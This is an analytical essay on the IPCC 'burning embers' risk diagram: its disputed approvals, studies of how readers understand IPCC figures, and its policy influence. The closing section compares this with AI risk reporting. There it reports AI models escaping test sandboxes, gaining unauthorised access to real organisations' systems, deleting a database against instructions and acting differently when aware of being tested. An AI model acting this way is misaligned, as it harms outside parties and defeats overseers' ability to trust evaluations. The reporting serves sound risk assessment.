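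Schneider wrote in his memoir *Science as a Contact Sport* (2009) that the main opposition to the diagram at the Brussels session came from officials representing the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. He added that some scientists from other countries found the colours too subjective, and that many delegates from Europe, Canada, New Zealand and small island states demanded that the diagram be included. The geographer Martin Mahony, who had studied the diagram with Mike Hulme, quoted the passage in a 2014 blog post.

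Schneider also told Andrew Revkin of the *New York Times* that the four governments had called the diagram too much of a "judgment". Revkin named the same four countries in a passage quoted in Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC*, but attributed the claim to others ("they say"). Since Schneider was one of Revkin's sources, the newspaper report adds little independent support.

The table compares Schneider's account with the other evidence.

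| Point | Schneider | Earth Negotiations Bulletin on the figure | Other evidence from 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed it | Asked for time and proposed the Synthesis Report | Asked in November for cuts to the text on reasons for concern |
| China | Opposed it | No comment reported | Asked in November to delete a statement about larger risks at lower warming |
| Saudi Arabia | Opposed it | No comment reported | Supported deleting the Article 2 reference in Brussels |
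| Russia | Opposed it | No comment reported | Defended the Article 2 reference in Brussels |
| Doubts elsewhere | Some scientists found it too subjective | Switzerland called it too vague | The authors said in November that a figure would be difficult to produce |

The Bulletin's report summarizes the discussion of the diagram in a few sentences. Delegates may have objected in private or on Thursday without any reporter writing it down, so the missing comments do not prove Schneider wrong. He knew the chapter and the meeting well, but he was defending his own chapter's figure, and his account appeared about two years later.

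Belgium's comments from November 2007 are useful because Belgium strongly supported the diagram and wrote only seven months after the Brussels meeting. It said that there had not been enough time in Brussels for a full discussion and that several delegations had suggested putting the diagram in the Synthesis Report instead. It did not mention a group of four opponents, but governments tend to be polite in official comments, and "several delegations" could include some of the four.

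The claim that the United States resisted the diagram is therefore well supported, although the Bulletin's report describes a request for delay rather than a refusal. China and Saudi Arabia plausibly opposed it too, because both repeatedly tried to weaken or remove related findings. The claim that Russia opposed it depends most heavily on Schneider's account. Russia objected to the emissions scenarios in the table of impacts, but on Article 2 it sided with the authors against the United States and Saudi Arabia.

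### Why the diagram was left out

Schneider thought fossil-fuel interests explained the opposition. The four countries he named were all large producers or users of fossil fuels, and a figure with more red strengthened the case for cutting emissions. Under the consensus rule, a small group of countries could have blocked the figure.

But this explanation does not fit all the countries involved. Canada is a large oil and gas producer, yet Schneider listed it among the places whose delegates demanded the figure. Switzerland has no comparable industry to protect, yet it is the only country the Bulletin reported as criticising the figure itself. Economic interests may well have influenced some delegations, but no document from either session shows that they decided the outcome.

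The procedural objection was valid whatever the motives of those who raised it. The authors asked governments to approve a figure that was not in the chapter and that reviewers had not seen in the drafts. Delegates had about a day to consider it, during a session that was already running late.

Procedural objections explain the April dispute better than the one in November. Supporters had seven months to prepare for the November session in Valencia, and Belgium had circulated the figure beforehand. The United States had suggested the Synthesis Report as a better place for the diagram, but by November it wanted to delete much of the text that the diagram would have illustrated, which makes its earlier request for more time look less purely practical. Still, the figure was not in any of the working groups' reports, so the procedural problem remained.

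*Doubts among scientists* also mattered. Some of Working Group II's leaders disliked this way of presenting the risks. Some reviewers for *Nature* and *Science*, who had no delegation to answer to, later found the diagram too subjective as well, so a delegate who called it too much of a judgment was not necessarily looking for an excuse.

Schneider rejected it because the 2001 diagram had also been a judgment and the new one merely updated it. Governments had accepted such a figure before, but they weren't necessarily wrong to ask for more the second time, especially as the 2001 team had left no systematic record of how it placed the colours.

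Mahony offers a fourth explanation, based on national ideas of objectivity. He draws on Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how countries decide which scientific claims to trust. She argues that in American politics, numbers and formal risk analysis help to settle disputes between groups that distrust each other. Experts are expected to measure risks first and leave value judgements to a later, political stage. Someone with this view would think it improper to combine measurements and value judgements in a blurred colour, even if they had no financial interest in oil.

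German policy relies more on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act on early signs of harm before they have full proof. A German reviewer might therefore accept the use of judgment but worry that the colours would delay action. This account fits the comments on the 2001 draft well and helps explain why the American objections were so similar in two reviews several years apart.

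Mahony gives the example of Indur Goklany, a policy analyst at the US Department of the Interior who often represented the United States at the IPCC. In 2001 Goklany published a book arguing that the usual form of the precautionary principle overlooks the harm that regulation can do to economic growth, and the chance that growth and technology will offset future damage. He reviewed the 2007 report as an expert and got his work cited in chapter 19.

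The theory has limits. The published comments do not identify the individuals who wrote them, so a comment may reflect one reviewer's opinion more than a national tradition. France also wanted to remove the passage on ethics, and Australia wanted to remove the EU's name from a threshold, so the United States was not alone in wanting to keep values out of the report. The comparison covers mainly the United States and Germany, and it does little to explain why China, Russia or Saudi Arabia might have opposed the diagram. It also does not rule out economic interests, because a government that wants to avoid regulation can sincerely hold a strict standard of proof or simply use one.

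The best-documented reason the diagram was excluded in April is that it was late. In November, the best-documented obstacles were American opposition to the whole section and the authors' reluctance to produce a figure. Schneider's account that four governments acted to protect fossil fuels may be partly right, but it leaves out the weaknesses that made the diagram easy to oppose.

### Why the text passed when the picture did not

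The written findings relied on much the same expert judgment as the diagram. Delegates who approved a statement that the reasons for concern had become stronger could not consistently reject the diagram just because it relied on expert judgment, so something else about it must have made it harder to accept.

One difference between the text and the diagram is that delegates can negotiate text a word at a time. In Valencia they replaced "greatest" with "greater" in a sentence about the risk to poorer and low-latitude areas. They removed "long-term and irreversible impacts" from a heading at the request of the United States. When South Africa proposed saying that confidence in one finding had risen from medium to high, China objected, and the final version says only that confidence "has increased". Each change let a delegation accept text it had opposed.

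Delegates can make few compromises of this kind over a column of colour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the authors start the red at 1°C and one government wants it at 2°C. Delegates can't settle on 1.5°C simply because it is halfway, since the position is meant to reflect the evidence. Removing the whole figure would be easier than moving the red, because the authors would have to justify the new temperature from the studies, and the change would alter how that column compared with the other four.

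Authors can also write that risks have become stronger without specifying the temperature at which each one becomes high. But a diagram must show a colour at every height, so to draw the five columns they have to choose a temperature for every transition, including those with little evidence.

The draft Synthesis Report said that the reasons for concern were stronger, "with larger risks at lower temperature increases". Norway asked whether "lower" was a typing error for "higher", South Korea asked for the same correction, and the United Kingdom and Canada found the sentence ambiguous. The sentence was meant to say that a given level of risk now began at a lower temperature than the 2001 assessment had found. Germany had requested two sets of columns side by side, which would have made this much clearer.

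Schneider believed the governments accepted the text because words have less force than a colourful, well-known chart. He was probably partly right, since supporters wanted the diagram for the same reason. But the text had also been through the normal drafts and reviews, which the new figure had not. Delegates in Brussels did approve a table of impacts, which suggests they could accept a graphic when they had several days to change it and could trace each entry to a chapter.

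### The 2014 dispute over temperature targets

The diagram returned in Working Group II's 2014 summary. The chapter behind the summary explained the colour changes over about ten pages, which avoided the main procedural problem of 2007 because delegates could check the figure against the chapter.

Mahony, relying on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report of the session, describes long negotiations between governments over whether to draw dotted lines across the diagram at temperatures that matched policy targets, such as 1.5°C and 2°C. The figure became cluttered as delegations with different preferences added to it. In the end the United Kingdom proposed removing all the dotted lines so that the diagram would "appear scientifically neutral".

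Drawing a line at 1.5°C, 2°C or both would have had political effects, even with the colours unchanged, because readers could have judged each target by the colours its line crossed. In the 2014 columns, the risk to unique and threatened systems and the risk from extreme weather are both already high at 2°C. A line there would have passed through red in both columns, which readers could have taken as evidence that the target was too weak. A line at 1.5°C would have crossed slightly lower risks and given more prominence to a stricter target that many governments had not accepted.

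Without the lines, the diagram still had its temperature scale, so readers could find either target. The 2007 chapter had similarly dropped the EU's name from a threshold but kept the threshold. Such changes keep the IPCC from appearing to endorse a policy but remove very little information. Others can also add the lines again, as the organisers of the 2009 Copenhagen conference had done with the 2001 diagram.

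### Approvals since 2018

Governments have since approved embers diagrams in several more Summaries for Policymakers: those of the 2018 Special Report on 1.5°C of warming, the two Special Reports of 2019, the 2022 impacts report and the 2023 Synthesis Report. Delegates decide by consensus, so no government can have maintained an objection to these figures until the end. There may still have been disputes, since delegates can argue over captions, labels and layout before they accept a figure.

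Better methods probably made the diagrams easier to defend. Delegates can still dispute where a colour changes, but they have less reason to complain that the authors have hidden how they chose that point, because the temperatures, confidence levels and tables of evidence are published.

The political setting had also changed. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also invited the IPCC to write the 2018 report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Once governments had asked about a particular temperature, it was harder to argue that a chart of risk by temperature went beyond the IPCC's role. The two changes happened within a few years of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the approvals alone which mattered more.

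It is not yet clear whether this acceptance will hold in the seventh assessment, because no embers diagram from its main reports has reached an approval session. Any new diagram will need to appear in the draft chapters early enough for governments to review it, or it could face the same procedural objection as in 2007.

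## What readers and policymakers have taken from the diagram

Whether people understand the embers diagram and whether it has changed decisions are separate questions, since a policymaker can read it correctly and still ignore it, or act on a misreading. The evidence on both is mostly indirect. No published study seems to have asked readers to interpret an embers diagram and checked their answers. *Visuals*, Lorenzoni and Harold's review of research on IPCC figures, reports that most studies have dealt with figures on the physical science of climate change, not on its impacts. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other IPCC figures.

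### Reading a value and understanding it

A well-known graph in the 2007 report shows projected temperatures for several emissions scenarios. The gaps between the coloured lines show how much warming depends on future emissions, and the shading around each line shows how far climate models differ. McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015) discussed this graph in interviews with 43 people for *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*. Three were climate scientists, and the others included members of parliament, officials, journalists and academics.

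The 40 non-specialists read numbers off the graph fairly well, with an average score of 0.76 out of 1, but they averaged only 0.29 for comprehension. None could clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They tended to attribute all the uncertainty to the models, and some concluded that the science was too uncertain to use. One participant expressed "confidence in the data but no confidence in what I am reading".

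Readers of an embers diagram could make a similar mistake about the blur between colours, which can reflect gradual harm, uncertainty or disagreement. If they respond like the participants in McMahon and colleagues' study, many will think the blur means scientists don't know much. But the study's sample was small and highly educated, and the researchers warn against applying the results to policymakers in general.

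Battocletti (2023), in *People can understand IPCC visuals and are not influenced by colors*, reports better results from two online experiments in the United States, using figures from the IPCC's 2021 report. In the first, 977 people answered about 70% of the questions correctly. That is well above chance, but random guessing would get about 44% of the nine questions on the main figure right, because seven of them were true-or-false.

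In the second experiment, 1,169 people averaged 2.44 points out of 6 when tested on a graph of future emissions. While 79% could tell when the highest line would reach a certain level, only 40% picked the correct prediction from four options. As in the interviews, people found it easier to read a value than to work out what it implied. Most readers of a burning-embers diagram can therefore probably find the colour of a column at 2°C, but they are less likely to know what the colour means, for example that white has meant "undetectable" since 2014 and does not mean harmless.

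### Graphs that run the wrong way

Some IPCC graphs have misled most of the people tested. In *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts*, Fischer, Schütte and colleagues (2018) tested 58 people at the 2016 UN climate conference in Marrakesh and 82 mathematics students on three graphs from the 2014 report. The conference attendees scored 33% on average, and the students 38%.

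The hardest graph showed the cost-effectiveness of health measures on a reversed axis, with the best value on the left. Asked which of two measures was more cost-effective, only 26% of the conference attendees chose correctly. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the graph had misled them. The attendees' confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, whereas the more confident students tended to be more accurate.

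A later study, *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding* (Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues, 2020), tested 110 people from governments and non-governmental organisations in 54 countries, along with 33 German junior diplomats. One graph followed the usual convention that larger values mean larger impacts. In the other, taller bars meant that extreme heat would be rarer.

| Group | Correct on the conventional graph | Correct on the reversed graph |
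|---|---|---|
| 110 decision-makers | 76% | 41% |
| 33 junior diplomats | 85% | 46% |

Across both groups, 59 people chose northern Europe as the region with the most frequent heat extremes. It had the tallest bars, which meant it was the least affected. The reversed graph was also more complex, and the main comparison relied on one question per graph, so the reversal may not explain the whole difference. Only 11% of the decision-makers who received an invitation completed the survey.

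Readers who assume that higher means more will read a single embers diagram correctly, because higher up a column means both more warming and a more severe colour. Comparing two editions of the diagram is harder, because red that starts lower in the newer one means that the experts now see more risk. Norway and South Korea thought "lower" was a mistake when they read the same idea in the draft text of the 2007 Synthesis Report. Readers of the side-by-side columns in later reports might have similar trouble, though nobody appears to have tested this.

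### Captions and labels

Harold, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2019), in *Communication of IPCC visuals*, interviewed 18 IPCC authors, nearly all of whom had worked on the 2013 physical science summary. All 18 described the audience for IPCC figures as technical specialists in government, and 17 said that readers needed extra text or a spoken explanation to understand the figures.

The researchers also asked 38 students to rank the ten figures in that summary by difficulty. The students ranked figures as harder when they had more information, more colours and more tightly packed elements. By this standard, the five columns of the 2001 diagram are probably easier than the pages of regional columns in the 2022 report. But the students reported only how difficult the figures looked, and readers can still misunderstand a figure that looks simple.

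Policymakers may also look at a figure before they read anything else. In *Improving figures for climate change communications*, Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 policymakers and practitioners about three draft IPCC figures, none of them embers diagrams. Twelve said they looked at the figures before deciding which parts of a report to read. The median rating for ease of understanding was 3 out of 5 for each figure. Captions raised the rating to 4 for two figures but did not change it for the third.

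In 2001 the IPCC warned against reading exact thresholds from the embers diagram, but it put the warning in the caption. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues note that the media share IPCC figures without their captions. Readers who saw the diagram this way would see the colours but not the warning.

Research on "warming stripes" suggests that labels on the figure itself also matter. The stripes, a popular graphic, show past temperatures in blue and red, usually with no numbers. *Know Your Stripes* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that unlabelled stripes helped people estimate past or future warming. Adding dates and temperatures made their estimates more accurate. An embers diagram has a labelled temperature axis, so it should convey amounts of warming better than plain stripes do. Its colours are harder to label well because "high risk" is a judgment based on several criteria.

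The IPCC has begun to test its figures before publication. Lorenzoni and Harold describe how designers and specialists in cognition worked with authors on figures for the 2018 report on 1.5°C and the 2019 report on land, and gathered feedback from test users. Both reports contain embers diagrams, and this work may have made them clearer than the 2001 version. There has been little research on how policymakers received the new figures.

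### Whether red makes people more worried

Mahony and Hulme object that red suggests danger before any government has defined it. This implies that the colours influence readers, but the two experiments offer little support for that so far. In one, Battocletti recoloured an IPCC figure so that every increase in extreme weather was red and every decrease green. In the other, half the participants saw the worst emissions path in dark red and the rest saw it in light blue. The colours did not affect how worried people were about climate change in either experiment.

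Among participants who identified as Republicans, those who saw the red and green version understood the figure better. They also favoured higher fossil fuel subsidies and expressed more support for a carbon tax, an odd combination that Battocletti did not try to explain. Dawson and colleagues also found that the stripes did not raise people's perception of risk. Contrary to their expectations, people who saw the usual unlabelled stripes were less willing to change their behaviour than people who did not.

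These results weaken the claim that red alarms people automatically, but they don't rule it out for the embers diagram. Colour labelled a line or marked the direction of a change in Battocletti's figures, whereas in an embers diagram colour alone shows the judged level of risk, so it could have a stronger effect. A more direct test would be to show some readers the usual columns and others the same columns in shades of grey or blue.

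### The case against coloured risk grids

Companies and public agencies often rate risks on a coloured grid called a risk matrix, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a formal case against these grids in 2008. Embers diagrams also reduce risk to a few colours, so some of his objections could apply to them.

Suppose a grid counts a likelihood of at least 50% or a loss of at least $50 million as high. It colors a risk green if neither is high, yellow if one is, and red if both are. The expected loss, meaning the average loss over many such cases, is the likelihood multiplied by the loss.

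| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $48 million | Green | $21.6 million |
| B | 10% | $60 million | Yellow | $6.0 million |
| C | 55% | $55 million | Red | $30.3 million |
| D | 95% | $95 million | Red | $90.3 million |

The grid ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is more than three times as large. A manager who relied on the grid and could deal with only one of them would pick the wrong one. C and D have the same colour, although D's expected loss is about three times C's.

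The second problem applies to embers diagrams, since a column can stay purple while the risk continues to grow. The first can arise when someone compares different columns. A column can turn red because of a single criterion, so a red column might represent less expected harm than a yellow one that falls just short on several criteria. A government that used the colours at 2°C to decide which risk to spend money on first could make the same mistake as the manager.

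Comparing two temperatures within a column is safer than comparing different columns. The experts place the risk levels in order, so the colour never gets paler as warming increases. They don't usually calculate the colour from separate scores for likelihood and severity, though the 2019 ocean report, which added up scores, is a partial exception. The gradual transitions also avoid the sudden jump that a grid makes between 49% and 51%. On the whole, the diagram is better suited to comparing limits on warming than to ranking risks.

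### How negotiators use new information

Even policymakers who understand a figure may give it little weight. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* reports an experiment that Bosetti, Weber and colleagues ran with 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their countries' delegations.

The participants first estimated the chances that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or above 4°C. The researchers then showed them climate models' predictions for one path of emissions and asked them to estimate the same chances for that path. 19% adopted the models' predictions almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change any of their four estimates. On average, the policymakers' answers remained closer to their original estimates than to the models' predictions.

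In a comparison group of 140 business students, 25% gave answers almost identical to the models' results, and the students generally moved further from their original beliefs than the policymakers did. The policymakers were more confident in their first estimates, which may partly explain the difference. Negotiators may also have hesitated to give an answer that conflicted with their country's position. Some participants may have considered whether the emissions path was realistic instead of taking it as given.

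Participants saw the forecasts in one of three formats: a box covering 90% of the predictions, the same box plus the outliers, or a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw all the dots were more likely to give answers close to the forecasts, except for warming above 4°C. The format had no significant effect on the students, so testing only students would not have revealed this benefit.

This gives some support to printing individual experts' answers beside each finished column of an embers diagram. Policymakers might take a transition more seriously if they could see that most of the experts had chosen similar temperatures. But the dots in the Paris experiment were forecasts of temperature, whereas the experts' answers would also reflect what they consider severe. Policymakers might find a spread of opinions less persuasive than a spread of model results.

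### The 2°C limit came first

The 2°C limit cannot have come from the embers diagram. The limit was proposed in the traffic-light chart in 1990, and the European Union adopted it in 1996, five years before the IPCC published the first embers diagram. The phrase "well below 2℃" in the Paris goal is also older than the diagram, as it appears in the 1991 passage by Vellinga and Swart that Mahony and Hulme quote. The 2001 diagram did not point to 2°C in particular either. When Schneider and Mastrandrea weighted its columns equally, they got a median threshold for danger of about 3.5°C.

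The diagram may still have helped governments to defend or spread an existing limit. *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management*, a paper on extreme weather in Austria, states that the diagram informed both the 2°C target adopted at a UN conference in 2010 and the later 1.5°C target. The claim about the 2°C target is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the updated diagram in 2007, only three years before the target's adoption. Negotiators could have seen the 2001 diagram or the 2009 journal version, but they evidently did not need a new IPCC-approved one.

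### The Paris Agreement

The diagram could more plausibly have influenced the move from 2°C to the stricter Paris goal of "well below 2°C", with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. Two of the five columns in the 2014 version were already red at 2°C, so a reader could reasonably conclude that limiting warming to 2°C would not avoid serious harm.

Such evidence could also reach negotiators through a formal route. From 2013 to 2015, scientists and government delegates met in a structured expert dialogue under the climate convention, as part of a review of the long-term temperature goal. The 2015 report that turned the columns into scores was also published under the convention, so negotiators had access to the judgments behind the diagram before they met in Paris.

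Zommers and colleagues, who helped to write some of the IPCC's reports, say that the Paris goal "was informed by IPCC reports", which had indicated increasingly high risks and limited capacity to adapt beyond 1.5 or 2°C. Their claim is about whole reports rather than the diagram specifically. It is plausible, but "informed" could mean that the evidence changed a government's position or gave it a new argument for a position it already held.

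The diagram's own contribution is even harder to isolate, because the 2014 report made the same points in words. Small island states had also been campaigning for a 1.5°C limit for years, and they might have won the stricter wording without the diagram. Any influence the diagram had might also have depended on their campaign.

In Bosetti and colleagues' experiment, the policymakers in Paris first estimated the probability of keeping warming below 2°C based on countries' pledges, and their median estimate was 8%. The conference nevertheless adopted a goal of staying well below 2°C. Since most of the policymakers evidently did not expect this outcome, the goal more likely reflected what governments considered acceptable. The embers diagram is relevant to that judgment, but so are moral arguments and bargaining.

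The order of events is clearer for the 2018 report on 1.5°C, where a request from governments shaped the range of warming that the experts assessed. *Threshold, budget and deadline* argues that the Paris Agreement and the 2018 report together made 1.5°C appear safer than 2°C and preferable to it. The diagram and the targets have therefore probably influenced each other.

### Campaigns and other reuse

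Campaigners and scientists have adapted the diagram for their own purposes. Mahony and Hulme's examples include a 2009 post by Greenpeace Australia Pacific, a United Nations Environment Programme compendium from the same year, and a 2010 paper by Gary Yohe that extended the approach to reasons for concern in the United States. Yohe co-wrote the 2009 update, so his paper was not an independent endorsement of the approach.

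Some of these uses make the diagram more exact than its authors intended. In the 2009 Copenhagen conference report, the line across the columns was labelled "2°C guardrail", which implied a sharp boundary between safety and danger, although the colours on either side were almost the same. Schneider and Mastrandrea's calculation also replaced each blurred transition with a single point. Mahony and Hulme summarise the change as "Point becomes blur, blur becomes point", because the diagram's authors had first blurred specific findings to make the colours.

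In a later article, Greenpeace reproduces the columns up to the sixth assessment and explains them to supporters. Much of the article is accurate, and it includes the IPCC's confidence levels for the risks at 1.5°C. But it presents the 2009 version as the IPCC's "next iteration", although that version appeared in a scientific journal without government approval. Greenpeace also concludes from this version that 2°C "could no longer be considered safe by any means", but the diagram has no level called "safe".

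The same article claims that every edition has placed higher risks at lower temperatures, but the extreme weather column of 2014 is an exception. It also treats the addition of purple as a sign of deepening concern, although the new scale could darken the top of a column without any change in the evidence.

These errors make the trend look simpler and more official than it was, but they do not reverse it. It is unclear how many people have seen such versions. Lorenzoni and Harold report that little is known about how IPCC figures circulate after publication, or how their meaning changes when others reuse them.

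### How much influence the evidence can show

Governments argued hard over the diagram in 2007 and 2014, which is the strongest evidence that it matters politically. They would have had little reason to argue if they thought nobody would use it, so the disputes show that they expected it to influence people, but not whether it did.

The diagram probably also helped to establish the idea of a temperature limit, but the evidence does not show that any government chose a different target because of it. To show this, researchers would need records of a delegation changing its position after discussing the columns, or interviews with negotiators explaining what the figure added to the text. Even this evidence could be misleading, because officials tend to cite science for decisions they have already made on other grounds.

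## How AI risk levels are presented to policymakers today

No single figure shows policymakers how dangerous AI systems are. Instead, they can read an international scientific report, companies' ratings of their own models, surveys of experts and briefing papers from research groups. These documents use the same words for different things. One company uses "high" to describe what a model could do without safeguards, while another uses "low" to describe the danger that remains with safeguards in place.

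### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest counterpart to an IPCC assessment. It grew out of a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The more than 100 experts who contributed review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but they don't recommend policies.

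Governments have a weaker role here than at the IPCC. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. This prevents a few delegations from blocking a figure, as they could at the IPCC in 2007. The drawback is that governments haven't agreed to the wording, so they can more easily disown a finding they dislike than if they had approved it line by line.

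The writers judge the strength of the evidence for each risk and describe it in prose. Readers can follow the references back to the studies, but they get no confidence level beside each finding and no figure that grades the risks on a common scale. They have to work out for themselves whether, for example, cyberattacks are a more serious risk than loss of control.

Official documents define "loss of control" differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared two definitions. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, humans only have to be unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A coding system once deleted a company's entire production database although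 its users had told it to change nothing. That case fits the European definition but not the report's, because people regained control easily. Two groups of experts could therefore disagree about whether the same incident means the risk has already appeared.

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. Their mandate calls for an annual summary that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive, a rule much like the IPCC's. It doesn't call for a common scale of risk levels, and governments discuss the summary without approving it line by line.

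### Company tiers and coloured zones

AI companies publish frameworks with risk tiers, which are named levels of danger or required protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open up new routes. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions.

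Both companies test how well a model performs, and their staff then judge whether that performance would help someone cause severe harm. This judgment sets the model's tier, which determines the safeguards it needs. A tier is therefore more a trigger for safeguards than a measure of the risk that remains once they are in place. A model in the High tier with strong safeguards might pose less risk than a weaker model with none. Company frameworks have no counterpart to the IPCC's paired columns, which would show the risk both with and without safeguards.

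In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that gives less weight to yes-or-no capability thresholds and more to overall assessments of risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that companies publish with new models), describes the policy. Overall assessments matter more now partly because Anthropic's models reach the top of the scale on many of the older tests.

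The remaining thresholds can be hard to trace. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and decided in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the system card's results in his review of the decision. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

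Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. A reader can see that 15 days is more than 8.4 and that 3 out of 10 is a low score, but cannot tell whether 30 days or a score of 5 would have changed the decision. The 2001 embers diagram had the same weakness.

A framework from China comes closest to the embers diagram in appearance. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It has three zones:

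- Green: developers can manage the risk with routine deployment and monitoring
- Yellow: the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment
- Red: developers should suspend development, deployment or both

The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as the limit of tolerable risk. In a companion study that year, the laboratory's researchers tested recent models and placed none in the red zone. They placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. They found no model past the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that result covers models from mid-2025 and is now out of date.

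These colours have a different meaning from the IPCC's. Red means a developer should stop, an instruction the IPCC's rule on policy neutrality would not allow. The lines are sharp, so they don't show how unsure the researchers are about where danger starts. The framework also uses green, which a minister could misread as "no risk", as early viewers of the IPCC's draft did.

### How Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.2

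Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". This rating concerns the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe by pursuing aims or behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

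The wording comes from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's models that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the fullest version of the argument. Under the February policy, the company must discuss how each more capable model affects the previous Risk Report but doesn't have to redo the whole argument, so the November rating depends on the argument made in August.

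That argument is a chain of eight claims, most of which include a word for how likely or how serious something is:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| Severe misalignment that affects behaviour everywhere and that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
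| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The list of threats considered | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone built in deliberately | Low |

Several of these claims rest on further claims. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that undiscovered, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of the current ones each make it "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how the company trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". None of the four is as strong as "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. They combine at full strength only if they are independent, so the case is weaker if one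 hidden flaw could undermine several of them at once.

The size of the final risk depends on what numbers stand behind the words. Suppose, with invented values, that "very unlikely" means 2% and that safeguards described as "somewhat likely" to work succeed 60% of the time. The chance that undiscovered, pervasive misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is:

0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8%

A second reader might take the same words to mean 8% and 55%, which gives 0.08 × 0.45 = 3.6%. Both have read the argument correctly, but one finds the risk more than four times as large. Calling either result "low" requires a further judgment, because a 1% chance of a flood and a 1% chance of a global catastrophe call for very different responses.

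One prominent result for Mythos 5.2 comes from a test Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Kovacs (2026) also reported the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

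However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This makes good test results harder to interpret.

Incidents with earlier models also affected the rating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

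Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more incidents, which happened in tests by another evaluation partner. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar or worse severity.

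In June, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still gave that rating for Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The company disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, and the UK institute published its report on 4 August. The August Risk Report raised the rating to "low".

The model had not changed. In a later system card, for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the new rating to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The August report also acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the choice between the two ratings was a matter of judgment.

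IPCC authors can express greater doubt without changing the risk level, by lowering the confidence level of a transition or drawing it wider, whereas Anthropic expressed it by raising the risk level. This is reasonable if the level is meant to cover everything that might go wrong, because someone who is less sure that a danger is tiny should expect more harm on average. But a policymaker who sees only "low" can't tell whether the company found more danger or became less confident.

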